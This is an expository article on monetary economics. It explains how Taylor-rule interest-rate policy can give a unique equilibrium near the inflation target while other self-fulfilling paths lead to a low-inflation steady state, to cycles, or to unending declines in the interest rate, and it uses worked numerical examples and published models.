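# Local determinacy and global multiplicity of self-fulfilling equilibrium paths

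## Self-fulfilling paths and what local uniqueness means

Local determinacy and global multiplicity are properties of models in which people's expectations help bring about the events they expect. A steady state is a situation in which nothing changes from one period to the next. A model has local determinacy at a steady state if exactly one path that fulfills everyone's expectations stays close to that state forever. It has global multiplicity if more than one path fulfills everyone's expectations when paths may go further away. A model can have both properties. The best-studied case is in monetary economics, where a central bank sets an interest rate and the public's forecast of inflation affects inflation itself. The same distinction matters for any predictor whose forecasts influence the events it forecasts.

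### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

A forecast is self-consistent, or self-fulfilling, if it comes true when people believe it and act on it. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank in 1932 that would have survived if a rumour of insolvency had not led depositors to withdraw their money. "The bank will fail" is therefore a self-consistent forecast. So is "the bank will survive", because depositors who believe it leave their money where it is. The bank's loans and reserves are the same in both cases, and only the belief differs. Merton contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. He also noted the reverse case, a prophecy that fails because it changes behaviour.

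The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig later built a formal model of bank runs. The Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) explains that banks are vulnerable because they make long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw on any day, so a rumour can start a run whether or not it is true. With government deposit insurance, depositors who are sure of getting their money back have no reason to queue, so the belief that the bank will fail no longer makes it fail.

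Unlike a bank run, which is a single event, inflation unfolds over time. Inflation this year depends on what people expect it to be next year, and inflation next year will depend on what they then expect for the year after. So a forecast has to cover the whole future before anyone can check whether it is self-consistent. An equilibrium path is a sequence of outcomes along which every expectation comes true and every constraint of the model holds. A steady state is an equilibrium path on which nothing changes.

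### From two equations to a forward map

*Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules* (Cochrane, 2011) and *Notes on Determinacy with Interest Rate Rules* (Sims, 2024) both start from a two-equation model. One equation is the Fisher relation, in which the nominal interest rate (the rate a bank quotes) equals the real interest rate plus expected inflation. A lender who charges 4% while prices rise by 2% can buy about 2% more goods when the borrower repays. In this model, prices adjust freely and output is constant, so the central bank cannot change the real rate. If the real rate is 2%, a nominal rate of 4% goes with expected inflation of 2%, and a nominal rate of 5% with 3%.

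The other equation is the central bank's formula for setting the nominal rate. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed one that fitted the decisions of the US Federal Reserve closely between 1987 and 1992. It combines a real rate of 2%, an inflation target of 2% and a response to the level of output. With output on its trend, the Taylor rule reduces to

nominal rate = 4 + 1.5 × (inflation − 2).

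The number 1.5 is the response to inflation. The Taylor principle requires this response to exceed one, so that the interest rate moves by more than one point for each point of inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* explains that real policymakers consult such formulas but don't follow them mechanically. The theory assumes that the central bank follows the formula exactly and that everybody knows it.

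Both equations give the nominal rate, so their right-hand sides must be equal: 2 plus expected inflation on one side, 4 + 1.5 × (inflation − 2) on the other. Rearranging gives

expected inflation next year = 2 + 1.5 × (inflation this year − 2).

This is the forward map. It gives the inflation people must expect next year for this year's inflation to be part of an equilibrium. Only 2% maps to itself, so the target is the only steady state, provided the central bank can set any interest rate the formula produces, including a negative one.

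Suppose inflation this year is 2.1%. The central bank sets the interest rate at 4.15%, so with a real rate of 2%, people must expect inflation of 2.15% next year. For their expectation to come true, inflation must reach 2.15%. The central bank then sets the rate at 4.225%, which requires inflation of 2.225% the year after. The gap between inflation and the 2% target grows by half each year, so after *T* years it is 1.5 to the power *T* times the initial gap. If inflation starts at 1.9%, it falls below the target by the same amounts. The table also includes a weaker rule, with a response of 0.8.

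| Year | Response 1.5, start at 2.1% | Response 1.5, start at 1.9% | Response 0.8, start at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 1.90 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.85 | 4.40 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 1.78 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 3.54 |
| 4 | 2.51 | 1.49 | 3.23 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 1.24 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 7.77 | −3.77 | 2.32 |

In this model, then, a rule that central banks adopt to control inflation drives it away from the target, contrary to the usual account. The Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy* justifies the Taylor principle by its effect on demand: a large enough rise in the nominal rate raises the real rate, so borrowing becomes more expensive, sales grow more slowly and firms raise their prices less. Sims traces this reasoning to the assumption that people expect next year's inflation to equal this year's. For example, if inflation rises from 2% to 3%, the central bank might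 raise the nominal rate from 4% to 5.5%. If people expect inflation to stay at 3%, the real rate rises from 2% to 2.5% and demand weakens. But if the real rate stays at 2% and people's forecasts are correct, a nominal rate of 5.5% requires inflation of 3.5% next year.

Cochrane uses a perverse rule to show that the result has little to do with the cooling story. Under this rule, the central bank cuts the interest rate by more than a point for each point of inflation. With a response of −1.5, a gap of 0.1 becomes −0.15, then 0.225, then −0.34, so inflation swings from one side of the target to the other, further each time. By the standard test, this rule determines inflation just as well as Taylor's does, because the test requires only divergence, whatever its direction.

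### Why economists read divergence as uniqueness

In most systems this kind of instability would be a defect. A ball could in principle rest on top of a hill, but the slightest displacement sends it down, so nobody would predict that it stays there. The ball starts from a given position, but inflation in this model is a jump variable, which means that expectations set its starting value and it inherits none from the past. Buiter (1983), in *Predetermined and Non-Predetermined Variables in Rational Expectations Models*, defined such a variable as one whose current value depends on current anticipations of the future, so that it can respond at once to news. A country's stock of factories is not a jump variable, because this year's stock depends on what firms built in earlier years.

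The forward map links each year to the next, but it leaves the value for year 0 open. Every starting value gives a path on which both equations hold and all forecasts come true, so the two equations alone have infinitely many solutions. Economists close the model by admitting only paths that stay near the target. With a response of 1.5, inflation keeps rising if it starts above 2% and keeps falling if it starts below, so the only path left is the one that stays at 2% for ever. Inflation therefore "jumps" to 2%, the one starting value from which it does not diverge.

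The same condition determines how inflation reacts to news. Suppose the central bank announces that it will set the rate half a point above its formula this year, a quarter of a point above it next year, and so on, halving the extra amount each year. Sims and Cochrane both derive the solution for a disturbance that fades in this way. Inflation falls at once by the extra amount divided by the difference between the response and the share of the extra amount that remains each year, here 0.5 divided by (1.5 − 0.5), or half a point. It therefore drops to 1.5%, then rises to 1.75%, 1.875% and back towards 2%. If inflation had stayed at 2% in the first year, the two equations would have required 2.5%, 3% and 3.6% in the following years, with no return to 2%. People in the model avoid this path by expecting inflation to fall, which makes it fall.

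Under the weaker rule, with a response of 0.8, the gap between inflation and its target shrinks by a fifth each year. Inflation that starts at 5% falls to 2.3% after ten years, and inflation that starts at 50% would also return to the target eventually. Every path that starts near the target stays near it, so requiring inflation to stay near the target rules out none of them, and the model doesn't determine this year's inflation. Davig and Leeper (2007) add in *Generalizing the Taylor Principle* that with a response below one, there are also solutions in which inflation moves with random events that have no bearing on the economy, only because people expect it to.

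The extreme case is a central bank that fixes the interest rate at 4% whatever happens. People must then expect 2% inflation from next year on, but this year's inflation can be anything. Economists knew about this problem long before Taylor's rule. *The Taylor Rule and Optimal Monetary Policy* (Woodford, 2001) recounts that Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace rejected interest-rate rules in 1975 because they would leave the price level undetermined. Bennett McCallum replied in 1981 that their argument applied to a rate set without regard to prices, and that a rate that responds to prices can avoid the problem. The Taylor principle specifies how strong that response must be. *Liquidity traps with global Taylor Rules* (Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2009) says that the resulting uniqueness near the target became a key theoretical argument for rules that satisfy the principle.

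### The whole path has to stay near

These arguments establish local determinacy, which means that exactly one equilibrium path stays in a small neighbourhood of a given steady state forever. In the example, other equilibrium paths also start in that neighbourhood, but they later leave it.

Suppose the neighbourhood is inflation between 1% and 3%. The path that starts at 2.1% leaves it in year 6, one that starts at 2.001% leaves in year 18, and one that starts at 2.000001% leaves in year 35. A path can start arbitrarily close to the 2% target and stay near it for decades, but the test still excludes it because it eventually leaves the neighbourhood. Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (1999) state explicitly in *The Perils of Taylor Rules* that the steady state is the only equilibrium if inflation must remain in a small neighbourhood of the target forever.

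Many economists state the requirement a little differently. Davig and Leeper call an equilibrium determinate if it is the only bounded one, meaning the only one that keeps inflation within some finite limits, however wide. The two requirements are equivalent in the example because the forward map is a straight line. A gap that grows by half each year eventually passes every limit, so a path that leaves the neighbourhood of the target is also unbounded. If the map is curved, a path may leave that neighbourhood and settle elsewhere, remaining bounded without staying near the target. Davig and Leeper use straight-line approximations, as most of this literature does, and treat the solutions as approximately valid close to the steady state when shocks are small.

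Larger models, with sticky prices and fluctuating output, apply the same idea by counting roots, the factors by which the separate components of a path grow or shrink each period. Local determinacy requires as many unstable roots (larger than one in size) as jump variables, and the stable roots correspond to the variables inherited from the past. Software for solving these models does the count automatically and reports a "unique stable solution" when the numbers match. Okano (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods*, warns against reading too much into that message. The count is a criterion for selecting one path from a larger set, so meeting it does not prove that the set had only one member.

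The excluded paths satisfy both of the model's equations. On the path that starts at 1.9%, the Fisher relation holds each year, the central bank follows its formula, and everyone's forecast is correct. Cochrane argues that no economic principle justifies discarding such paths just because inflation explodes. On the downward path, the formula gives an interest rate of about −1.8% by year 9. If the central bank cannot set rates below zero, this linear formula no longer describes its policy, and Benhabib and colleagues found that paths of this kind can end at a second steady state with low inflation. Whether uniqueness near the target means uniqueness overall therefore depends on where the paths that leave the target go.

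## How a lower bound on interest rates adds a second steady state and paths that lead to it

Interest rates have a lower bound because people can hold cash, which pays zero, so they have little reason to lend for less. In a 2001 article in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, Benhabib and colleagues worked out where the downward paths go when the central bank's rule includes this limit.

### Why the rule meets the Fisher line twice

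In a steady state, expected inflation equals current inflation, so the Fisher relation becomes

nominal rate = real rate + inflation.

On a graph with inflation on the horizontal axis, the Fisher relation is a straight line with a slope of one. The central bank's rule is a second curve, and steady states lie where the two meet. They meet at the target, where the Taylor principle makes the rule steeper than the Fisher line, so the rule lies below the line just to the left of the target.

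The Fisher line reaches zero where inflation equals minus the real rate, which is −2% in the example. The rule cannot set a rate below zero, so at −2% inflation it lies on or above the line. Because the rule is continuous and lies below the line near 2%, it must also meet the line at −2% or somewhere between −2% and 2%. At this lower meeting point the rule is normally flatter than the line, so policy is passive there.

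Real central banks change rates in steps, usually of a quarter of a point. Benhabib and colleagues point out that a rule with steps still cannot jump over the line, as long as it never gives a negative rate and never gives a higher rate for lower inflation. Just to the left of the target, the rule is below the line. As inflation falls further, the rule can jump only downwards, away from the line, because an upward jump would mean a higher interest rate at lower inflation. The rule can therefore end up above the line only if the line comes down to meet it.

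A rule that jumps upwards as inflation falls can avoid the second meeting point. Suppose the central bank follows the Taylor rule when inflation is zero or higher, but sets the rate at 3% whenever inflation is negative. At zero inflation the rule gives 1%, below the Fisher line at 2%. Just below zero inflation it gives 3%, above the line, so the two meet only at the target. Benhabib and colleagues set such rules aside because they find it implausible that a central bank would suddenly raise rates while inflation is falling. Alstadheim and Henderson, in *Price-Level Determinacy, Lower Bounds on the Nominal Interest Rate, and Liquidity Traps*, construct some that can exclude the low-inflation paths. A single steady state does not in general exclude such paths, since Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe find paths to a zero interest rate even under a rule that has only one.

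The second steady state alone would be only a weak objection to Taylor's rule. Benhabib and colleagues concede that inflation moves too smoothly for an economy that jumps between two steady states, and that policymakers are unlikely to alternate between active and passive policy. Their main result concerns the paths that connect the two steady states.

### From 1.9% to −2% in ten years

With a lower bound of zero, the rule in the example becomes

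nominal rate = the larger of 0 and 4 + 1.5 × (inflation − 2).

The rate reaches zero when inflation is −0.67%. Combining the rule with the Fisher relation, as Alstadheim and Henderson do, gives a forward map with a floor:

expected inflation next year = the larger of −2 and 2 + 1.5 × (inflation this year − 2).

| Year | Inflation (%) | Nominal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 3.78 |
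| 2 | 1.78 | 3.66 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 3.49 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 2.29 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 1.44 |
| 8 | −0.56 | 0.16 |
| 9 | −1.84 | 0 |
| 10 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 11 | −2.00 | 0 |

Inflation is the same through year 9 as it would be without a bound. In that year the central bank can set the rate no lower than zero, so people must expect inflation of −2%, not −3.77%, for the following year. At −2% the rate is zero again, so people keep expecting −2% and inflation stays there.

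Each row meets the conditions for an equilibrium. In year 5, for example, inflation is 1.24% and the central bank sets the rate at 2.86%, as its rule requires. Lenders expect inflation of 0.86% in year 6, so they expect a real return of 2%. At that return households are content to consume the same amount every year, which is what the economy produces, so nobody wants to borrow or lend more. Inflation in year 6 is 0.86%, as expected. The conditions also hold from year 9 on, when a zero interest rate and prices that fall by 2% a year again give lenders a real return of 2%.

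An equilibrium path must also satisfy the transversality condition, which requires the present value of a household's wealth to go to zero in the far future, because a household that accumulated wealth forever could make itself better off by spending some of it. Benhabib and colleagues satisfy this condition by assuming Ricardian fiscal policy, in which the government adjusts taxes to pay for public debt however prices move. Under that assumption, nothing in the model rules out the path.

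Inflation also stays between −2% and 2% along the path, so requiring only that paths be bounded no longer rules it out.

Inflation takes longer to reach −2% if it starts closer to the target. It gets there in year 21 if it starts a thousandth of a percentage point below 2%, and in year 38 if it starts a millionth of a point below. Alstadheim and Henderson show that inflation reaches −2% in finite time from every starting value between the two steady states. It gets there in one step from any starting value below −2%. Every starting value below the target therefore belongs to an equilibrium path. If inflation starts above the target, the floor has no effect and inflation rises without limit as before. Alstadheim and Henderson exclude those paths by assumption.

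Inflation reaches −2% sooner if the central bank responds more aggressively. With a response of 2, the gap between inflation and its target doubles each year, and inflation that starts at 1.9% reaches −2% in year 6.

Some central banks have set rates slightly below zero, so the true bound may be negative. Inflation in the second steady state equals the bound minus the real rate, so lowering the bound shifts that steady state without removing it. With a bound of −0.75%, it moves from −2% to −2.75%. The path from 1.9% is the same as before through year 9 and reaches −2.75% in year 10. The bound can also be positive. Alstadheim and Henderson mention a central bank that keeps rates high enough for money-market funds to stay in business. If that bank never set rates below 1%, the second steady state would be at −1%.

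Alstadheim and Henderson therefore distinguish the second steady state from a liquidity trap, the name it usually goes by. Conventionally, an economy is in a liquidity trap when people regard money and bonds as perfect substitutes, so that the central bank cannot lower the interest rate further by buying bonds. An economy whose central bank chooses to stop cutting the rate at 1% is not in a liquidity trap, but the bank's rule still has a second steady state. This is because the rule stops responding to falling inflation, whatever the reason it stops.

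### The flexible-price model in continuous time

Benhabib and colleagues use continuous-time models in which the interest-rate rule is a smooth curve that approaches zero without reaching it. Here π is inflation, R(π) is the nominal rate the rule sets at that inflation rate, and r is the rate at which households discount the future, which equals the real interest rate in a steady state.

In their simplest model, prices are flexible and households receive a fixed income of goods, all of which they consume. They hold bonds, which pay interest, and money, which pays none but is useful. Let λ be the marginal utility of consumption, the value to a household of a little more to consume. Households are content with their savings only if

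growth rate of λ = r + π − R(π).

The real return on bonds is R(π) − π. When it is below r, saving is worthwhile only if people will value goods more later, so λ must be rising.

Since consumption is constant, λ can change only if money affects it. Benhabib and colleagues assume that money and consumption are complements, which means that a household with more money gets more out of an extra unit of consumption. A higher interest rate makes money more costly to hold, so households hold less of it and λ is lower. This makes λ a decreasing function of the interest rate, λ = L(R). When inflation changes, the rule changes the interest rate, which changes λ. By the chain rule, λ changes at the speed L′(R) × R′(π) × dπ/dt. Setting this equal to the change that households' saving requires, L(R) × (r + π − R(π)), and rearranging gives

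dπ/dt = [−L(R) / (L′(R) × R′(π))] × [R(π) − π − r].

The first bracket is positive, because L and R′ are positive and L′ is negative. The direction of inflation therefore depends only on the second bracket, which is the height of the rule above the Fisher line. Inflation rises above the target and below the lower steady state, where the rule is above the line. It falls between the two steady states, where the rule is below the line. So inflation moves away from the target and towards the lower steady state from either side, and every initial inflation rate between the two gives an equilibrium path that ends at the lower one.

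If inflation starts just below the target, the central bank, following the active rule, has cut the nominal rate by more than inflation has fallen, so the real return is slightly below r. Households accept this return only if λ is rising. It rises only if they accumulate money, which they do only if the nominal rate is falling, and the central bank lowers the rate only if inflation is falling. The expectation of falling inflation is therefore self-consistent.

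The assumption about money is essential in this model. If money had no effect on λ, then λ would be constant and the saving condition would require R(π) = r + π at every moment, so inflation could only be at one of the two steady states and could not move gradually between them. If money and consumption were substitutes, L would be increasing and the directions would reverse, so inflation would move towards the target. The yearly example needs no such assumption, because the central bank responds to this year's inflation while the interest rate compensates lenders for next year's. Schmitt-Grohe and Uribe, in *Price Level Determinacy and Monetary Policy under a Balanced-Budget Requirement*, use another model with separate periods, in which people need cash to buy goods. They also found that a non-negative, non-decreasing rule leaves the price level undetermined, whether the response to inflation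 is strong or weak.

In the model of Benhabib and colleagues, the economy can end up in this trap just because people expect inflation to fall. Nothing else has to go wrong, and the real interest rate is positive throughout. They contrast this with Paul Krugman's 1998 account, in which the trap requires a negative real interest rate and a central bank that insists on stable prices.

### Sticky prices: a source, a saddle and the path between them

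Most work on Taylor rules assumes that prices adjust slowly, so Benhabib and colleagues repeat the analysis with sticky prices. Each household runs a firm, uses its own labour to make a distinct variety of good, and sets the price. It dislikes raising this price at any rate other than the target inflation rate, and the dislike grows with the square of the difference. Output can now vary, so the model has two variables that change over time, inflation and λ, and λ is high when consumption is low.

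As before, the saving condition implies that λ falls and consumption grows when the real interest rate is above r. A second equation describes how firms set prices. Changing prices quickly is costly, so firms start adjusting them ahead of time. Inflation is therefore above the target when firms expect high production costs and below it when they expect low ones. Production costs are high when output is high.

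The linear approximation near each steady state has two roots. In continuous time, a root with a positive real part means movement away from the steady state, and one with a negative real part movement towards it. When money doesn't affect the value of consumption, the two roots sum to r, which is positive. Their product has the same sign as the rule's slope minus one.

At the target, the slope exceeds one, so the product is positive and both roots have positive real parts. The target is therefore a source, meaning that paths leave it in every direction. With two jump variables and two unstable roots, it passes the usual test for local determinacy. At the low-inflation steady state, the slope is less than one, so the product is negative and the roots have opposite signs. This steady state is therefore a saddle, which paths can approach only along one curve, the stable arm. All other paths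 eventually move away.

In many economic models, a saddle guarantees a unique path because the economy inherits one variable and the other must jump to the matching point on the stable arm. Here inflation and consumption can both jump, so the economy can start at any point on the arm. From each point, it moves along the arm to the low-inflation steady state, and all forecasts come true.

Benhabib and colleagues trace the arm backwards in time from the low-inflation steady state and find that it winds around the target in ever tighter loops, so it contains points arbitrarily close to the target. They call a path like this, which leaves one steady state and arrives at another, a saddle connection.

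Hornstein, Hursey and Wolman (2014), in *Monetary Policy and Global Equilibria in an Economy with Capital*, use a similar model without capital to explain the last part of such a path. At the start of this part, inflation is at the target, but consumption is above normal and still rising. Households let consumption rise only if the real interest rate is above normal. The nominal rate is normal because inflation is on target, so people must expect inflation to fall. When it does, the central bank cuts the nominal rate by more than inflation has fallen. Consumption then grows more slowly and starts to decline, while inflation keeps falling. As inflation approaches its lower steady-state value, the central bank's cuts become smaller relative to the fall in inflation, and both inflation and consumption settle.

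### What the numbers look like

Benhabib and colleagues choose values to match the United States from 1960 to 1998. Inflation at the target is 4.2% a year and the nominal rate 6%, both close to the averages for that period, which leaves a real rate of 1.8%. The rule is

R(π) = 6 × exp[(1.5/6) × (π − 4.2)],

with rates in percent a year, so its slope at the target is Taylor's 1.5. Solving R(π) = 1.8 + π gives the second steady state.

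| | Target | Low-inflation steady state |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (%) | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Nominal rate (%) | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Slope of the rule | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| Type | Source | Saddle |

The nominal rate in the low-inflation steady state is 2.5%, well above zero. The bound matters here only because it forces the rule to flatten as inflation falls, and this smooth rule flattens long before the rate nears zero. Output hardly differs between the two steady states, since λ is 1.22 in both to two decimal places. "Liquidity trap" is therefore a strong term for the baseline outcome, in which inflation ends up 3.5 points below the central bank's goal.

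The two steady states remain connected under each of five changes, made one at a time: raising the slope of the rule at the target to 2, cutting the cost of changing prices to a tenth of its original value, raising the number of times money changes hands in a year from 3 to 20, raising the discount rate to 4%, and raising the average markup of prices over costs from 5% to 20%. With a slope of 2, the paper's formula gives inflation of about −0.6% and an interest rate of about 1.2% at the second steady state.

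In another check, they lower the target to 3%, and inflation in the second steady state is −0.5%. This figure is consistent with a nominal rate that is still 6% when inflation is at the target, which implies a real rate of 3%. If the real rate stayed at 1.8%, the same formula would give inflation of about 0.2%. The second steady state exists in both cases, but whether prices fall in it depends on the real rate.

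Benhabib and colleagues then let money affect the value of consumption. A path connects the target to the second steady state when money and consumption are anything from fairly strong complements to slight substitutes. If they are somewhat stronger substitutes, the target is no longer locally unique, because every path that starts near it returns to it. Benhabib and colleagues consider this a more severe case of multiplicity, since infinitely many paths then stay near the target forever.

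### What the propositions prove, and where cycles come in

The calibrated results are numerical. The formal propositions cover a narrower range of cases.

The first proposition applies when money does not affect the value of consumption. It holds if the real rate is positive but sufficiently small and the rule's slope is above one but sufficiently close to it. Paths that start near the target then converge either to the low-inflation steady state or to a limit cycle, a closed loop on which inflation and consumption circle the target forever. The proof works near a bifurcation, a set of parameter values at which the number or stability of steady states changes. The two steady states merge as the slope at the target approaches one. If the slope is one and the real rate is zero, both roots are zero, and a theorem by Kopell and Howard describes the patterns that can arise nearby.

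The proposition gives no threshold for "sufficiently small", so it does not guarantee the result for a slope of 1.5, where the evidence comes from the computed paths. Benhabib and colleagues argue that the general form of the equations makes similar results likely for other smooth rules and preferences, and they conjecture that the same holds in another standard model of sticky prices. Both expectations are reasonable, but the paper does not prove them. Piergallini (2026), in *Fiscal Dominance and Global Determinacy*, has since proved for a version without money that the connection exists for all admissible parameter values and that there are no cycles.

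The second proposition allows money to affect the value of consumption, and requires a slope close to one and a real rate close to a critical value. Under these conditions, infinitely many equilibrium paths start arbitrarily close to the target. Depending on the parameters, they return to the target, approach a limit cycle or go to the low-inflation steady state. A corollary gives a limited range of preferences for which the target is a source surrounded by a stable cycle, which nearby paths approach.

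When a stable cycle exists, there are even more equilibria than with a saddle connection. The economy can reach the cycle from anywhere in a region around the target, so initial inflation and consumption can be chosen separately, whereas it can reach the low-inflation steady state only from a single curve, which limits consumption to particular levels for a given initial inflation rate. Paths to the cycle never approach a second steady state, so finding all of a model's steady states would not reveal them.

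Under plausible parameter values, Benhabib and colleagues usually find the saddle connection rather than a cycle. Cycles appear more readily when the central bank responds to an average of past inflation, a type of rule economists had recommended because it makes the target locally unique. *Backward-Looking Interest-Rate Rules, Interest-Rate Smoothing, and Macroeconomic Instability* (Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2003) shows this in a model where higher interest rates also raise firms' costs. For plausible parameter values, stable cycles surround the target in this model, and a path that starts arbitrarily close to the target can end up on one of them. *Chaotic Interest Rate Rules* (Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2004) shows that equilibrium paths in related models can also be chaotic.

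### What an economist would see in the data

Along the computed saddle connection, yearly inflation varies between 0.7% and 5.7%. Policy is active whenever inflation is above 2.6%, so for long periods the central bank appears to be following the Taylor principle successfully. Benhabib and colleagues warn that an econometrician who estimated the rule from such data might well conclude that inflation was fluctuating steadily around the target, when the economy was moving toward the low-inflation steady state.

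In the calibration, the difference would be hard to detect. Near the target, the linear approximation gives swings of about six and a half years each, and their size grows at half the real rate, or about 0.9% a year. A swing of a tenth of a point would take roughly 250 years to grow to a full point. Forty years of data would contain about six swings, the last about 40% larger than the first, and ordinary shocks could easily hide that growth. The path moves much faster at the end. Close to the low-inflation steady state, the remaining gap halves in less than a year.

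By these figures, people in the model must forecast correctly through many decades of slowly widening swings. Consumption must also start at exactly the level that puts the economy on the stable arm. Discussing a later paper in this literature, Evans (2005), in *Comments on "The Design of Monetary and Fiscal Policy"*, called perfect foresight a very strong assumption and asked what would happen if people had to learn.

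Benhabib and colleagues write that central banks with an active policy near their target are "more likely to lead the economy into a deflationary spiral" than banks with a passive policy everywhere, such as a fixed interest rate. Their model cannot establish this, because it shows that paths to low inflation exist but assigns no probabilities to them. A fixed interest rate also leaves current inflation undetermined. In the abstract of the 1998 version, they write more cautiously that judging monetary policy by local techniques might lead to spurious recommendations.

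### Models with capital

The models described so far leave out capital, such as machines and buildings. Capital cannot jump, so one might hope that adding it would pin down the path.

Hornstein and colleagues test this numerically in a sticky-price model with capital and an inflation target of about 2% a year. The rule again produces two steady states. The steady state at the target is locally determinate, with one stable root for the one inherited variable. The low-inflation steady state has two stable roots, one more than uniqueness allows, so many paths lead to it.

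They then look for paths that start with the same amount of capital as at the target. According to the local test, exactly one path from there remains bounded, and it leads to the target. They find many others, all of which end at the low-inflation steady state. On one, inflation starts at its target value, and on another it starts at its value in the low-inflation steady state. They presume that there is a continuum of such paths but have not proved it.

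Most of these paths start near the target only in their capital stock, because consumption or inflation jumps away from its target value at once. Just one path has been found that starts near the target in all variables. Its swings widen and then shrink, much like those of the saddle connection in the model without capital. Adding capital therefore preserves the multiplicity, but "starting near the target" now usually means that only the capital stock starts there. An economy whose capital stock, consumption and inflation all look normal may be on a path to low inflation. An economy at the target can also move onto such a path if expectations suddenly change, and consumption and inflation change with them.

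These results depend on which inflation rate the central bank responds to. Hornstein and colleagues find that if the bank reacts to expected future inflation instead of current inflation, even the target is not locally unique.

Capital can also produce cycles without a lower bound. Benhabib and Eusepi (2005), in *The Design of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, use a rule with no bound at zero and an inflation target of zero. They consider price stickiness in which a firm keeps its price unchanged for a quarter with a probability between 0.77 and 0.84. In this range, the target is locally determinate if the response to inflation is barely above one or if it exceeds a higher critical value. Between these values, the target is not locally determinate, although the rule satisfies the Taylor principle. Just above the higher critical value, where the path is again locally unique, a closed curve surrounds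 the target. If the inherited capital stock is close to this curve, a continuum of starting values for consumption, costs and inflation leads to the curve.

Their explanation is based on production costs. Suppose people expect higher inflation. The central bank raises the interest rate, which reduces demand and so lowers firms' costs. Current inflation therefore rises by less than expected inflation, and the expectation can come true only if inflation keeps rising along a diverging path. If a higher interest rate also raises costs directly, current inflation can rise by more than expected inflation. Inflation then falls back from its initial jump, and the expectation comes true on a bounded path. Capital has a similar effect, because its return must keep up with the return on bonds. Benhabib and Eusepi caution that their global results may depend on how they model the cost of changing prices.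 Another common assumption, that only some firms can change their prices at any one time, gives the same local results but different equations further from the target.

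## Why one steady state is not enough for one path

The downward paths end at a second steady state, which exists because the central bank's rule flattens near the lower bound. A rule without a bound has only one steady state, but Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe show that whether it leaves only one equilibrium path depends on how people value money when interest rates are close to zero.

### An interest rate that falls forever

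Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe let the linear Taylor rule apply at every inflation rate, so policy is active everywhere and the rule meets the Fisher line only at the target. When inflation is low enough, the rule prescribes a negative interest rate. Nobody would observe one, because people can hold cash instead, so the negative rates are a commitment about situations that never arise in equilibrium. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe work out what happens if people believe this commitment, but take no position on whether people would.

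Their basic model is essentially the flexible-price model of Benhabib and colleagues. The marginal utility of consumption, λ = L(R), again falls when the nominal interest rate R rises, and households are content with their savings if λ grows at the rate r + π − R. With R* for the interest rate at the target and γ for the response to inflation, the rule implies π = π* + (R − R*)/γ. Substituting this into the saving condition gives

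dR/dt = [(1 − γ) × L(R) / (γ × L′(R))] × (R − R*).

The first bracket is positive, because γ exceeds one and L′ is negative. An interest rate that starts below R* therefore keeps falling.

In the running example, with a target of 2%, a real rate of 2% and a response of 1.5, inflation approaches −0.67% as the interest rate approaches zero. Lenders then earn a real return of only 0.67%, although households discount the future at 2%. They accept this return only if λ grows by 1.33% a year forever. As in the model with a bound, this growth requires money holdings to keep rising and the interest rate to keep falling, so the economy never reaches a steady state.

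The interest rate has only a finite distance left to fall, so it can keep falling forever only if ever smaller cuts are enough to keep raising λ as required. Preferences must therefore make the ratio L′(R)/L(R) grow without limit in absolute value as R approaches zero, so that each further cut of a hundredth of a point raises λ by a larger percentage. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe show that this is equivalent to a condition on the utility function: as money holdings grow, the rate at which extra money loses its usefulness must become negligible relative to the effect of extra money on the value of consumption. This condition holds for a standard family of utility functions with a constant elasticity of substitution between money and consumption.

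They solve the equation exactly for one member of that family, the Cobb-Douglas function. The table applies their solution to the running example. Money has a weight of 1/75 in utility there, so households hold about four months' spending in money when the interest rate is 4%.

| Year | Nominal rate (%) | Inflation (%) | Real return (%) | Money holdings (target = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.04 |
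| 2 | 3.11 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 1.09 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0.24 | −0.51 | 0.75 | 17 |
| 8 | 0.03 | −0.64 | 0.68 | 117 |
| 10 | 0.005 | −0.66 | 0.67 | 859 |

Every starting rate between zero and 4% gives such a path, so there is a continuum of them. Near the target they look much like the paths to the low-inflation steady state, but by year 10 they require the purchasing power of households' money to be more than 850 times its normal level. Piergallini cites several studies which find that money has only a small effect on the marginal utility of consumption. A smaller effect does not remove these paths from the model, but it means money holdings must eventually grow faster. If money had half the weight in utility, they would eventually have to grow twice as fast.

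Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe find the same kind of path in discrete time. Their evidence for sticky prices is narrower. They choose preferences for which the interest rate follows the same equation as before, then confirm in a numerical example that the implied working hours are feasible.

### When removing the bound does remove the paths

The result fails if utility is separable, that is, the sum of a term for consumption and a term for money. Money then has no effect on λ, so inflation must always be at a steady state, as in the model with a bound. Under the active rule, the target is the only steady state.

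The yearly example in the previous section belongs to this case. Without a bound, the path that starts at 1.9% requires a negative interest rate in year 9 and breaks off there, so it is not an equilibrium. With the bound, the path exists because the central bank stops cutting at zero. In economies of this kind, a believable commitment to negative rates would eliminate the downward paths.

Removing the bound can also work if people become satiated with money. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe use a model by Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey in which people need cash for some goods and can buy others on credit. Once households hold enough cash for all the cash goods they want, more cash is of no use to them. As the interest rate approaches zero, money holdings approach this amount and the ratio L′(R)/L(R) stays finite, so the rate cannot keep falling forever. It also cannot reach zero and stay there, because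 λ would then be constant, while the saving condition in the running example would still require it to grow by 1.33% a year.

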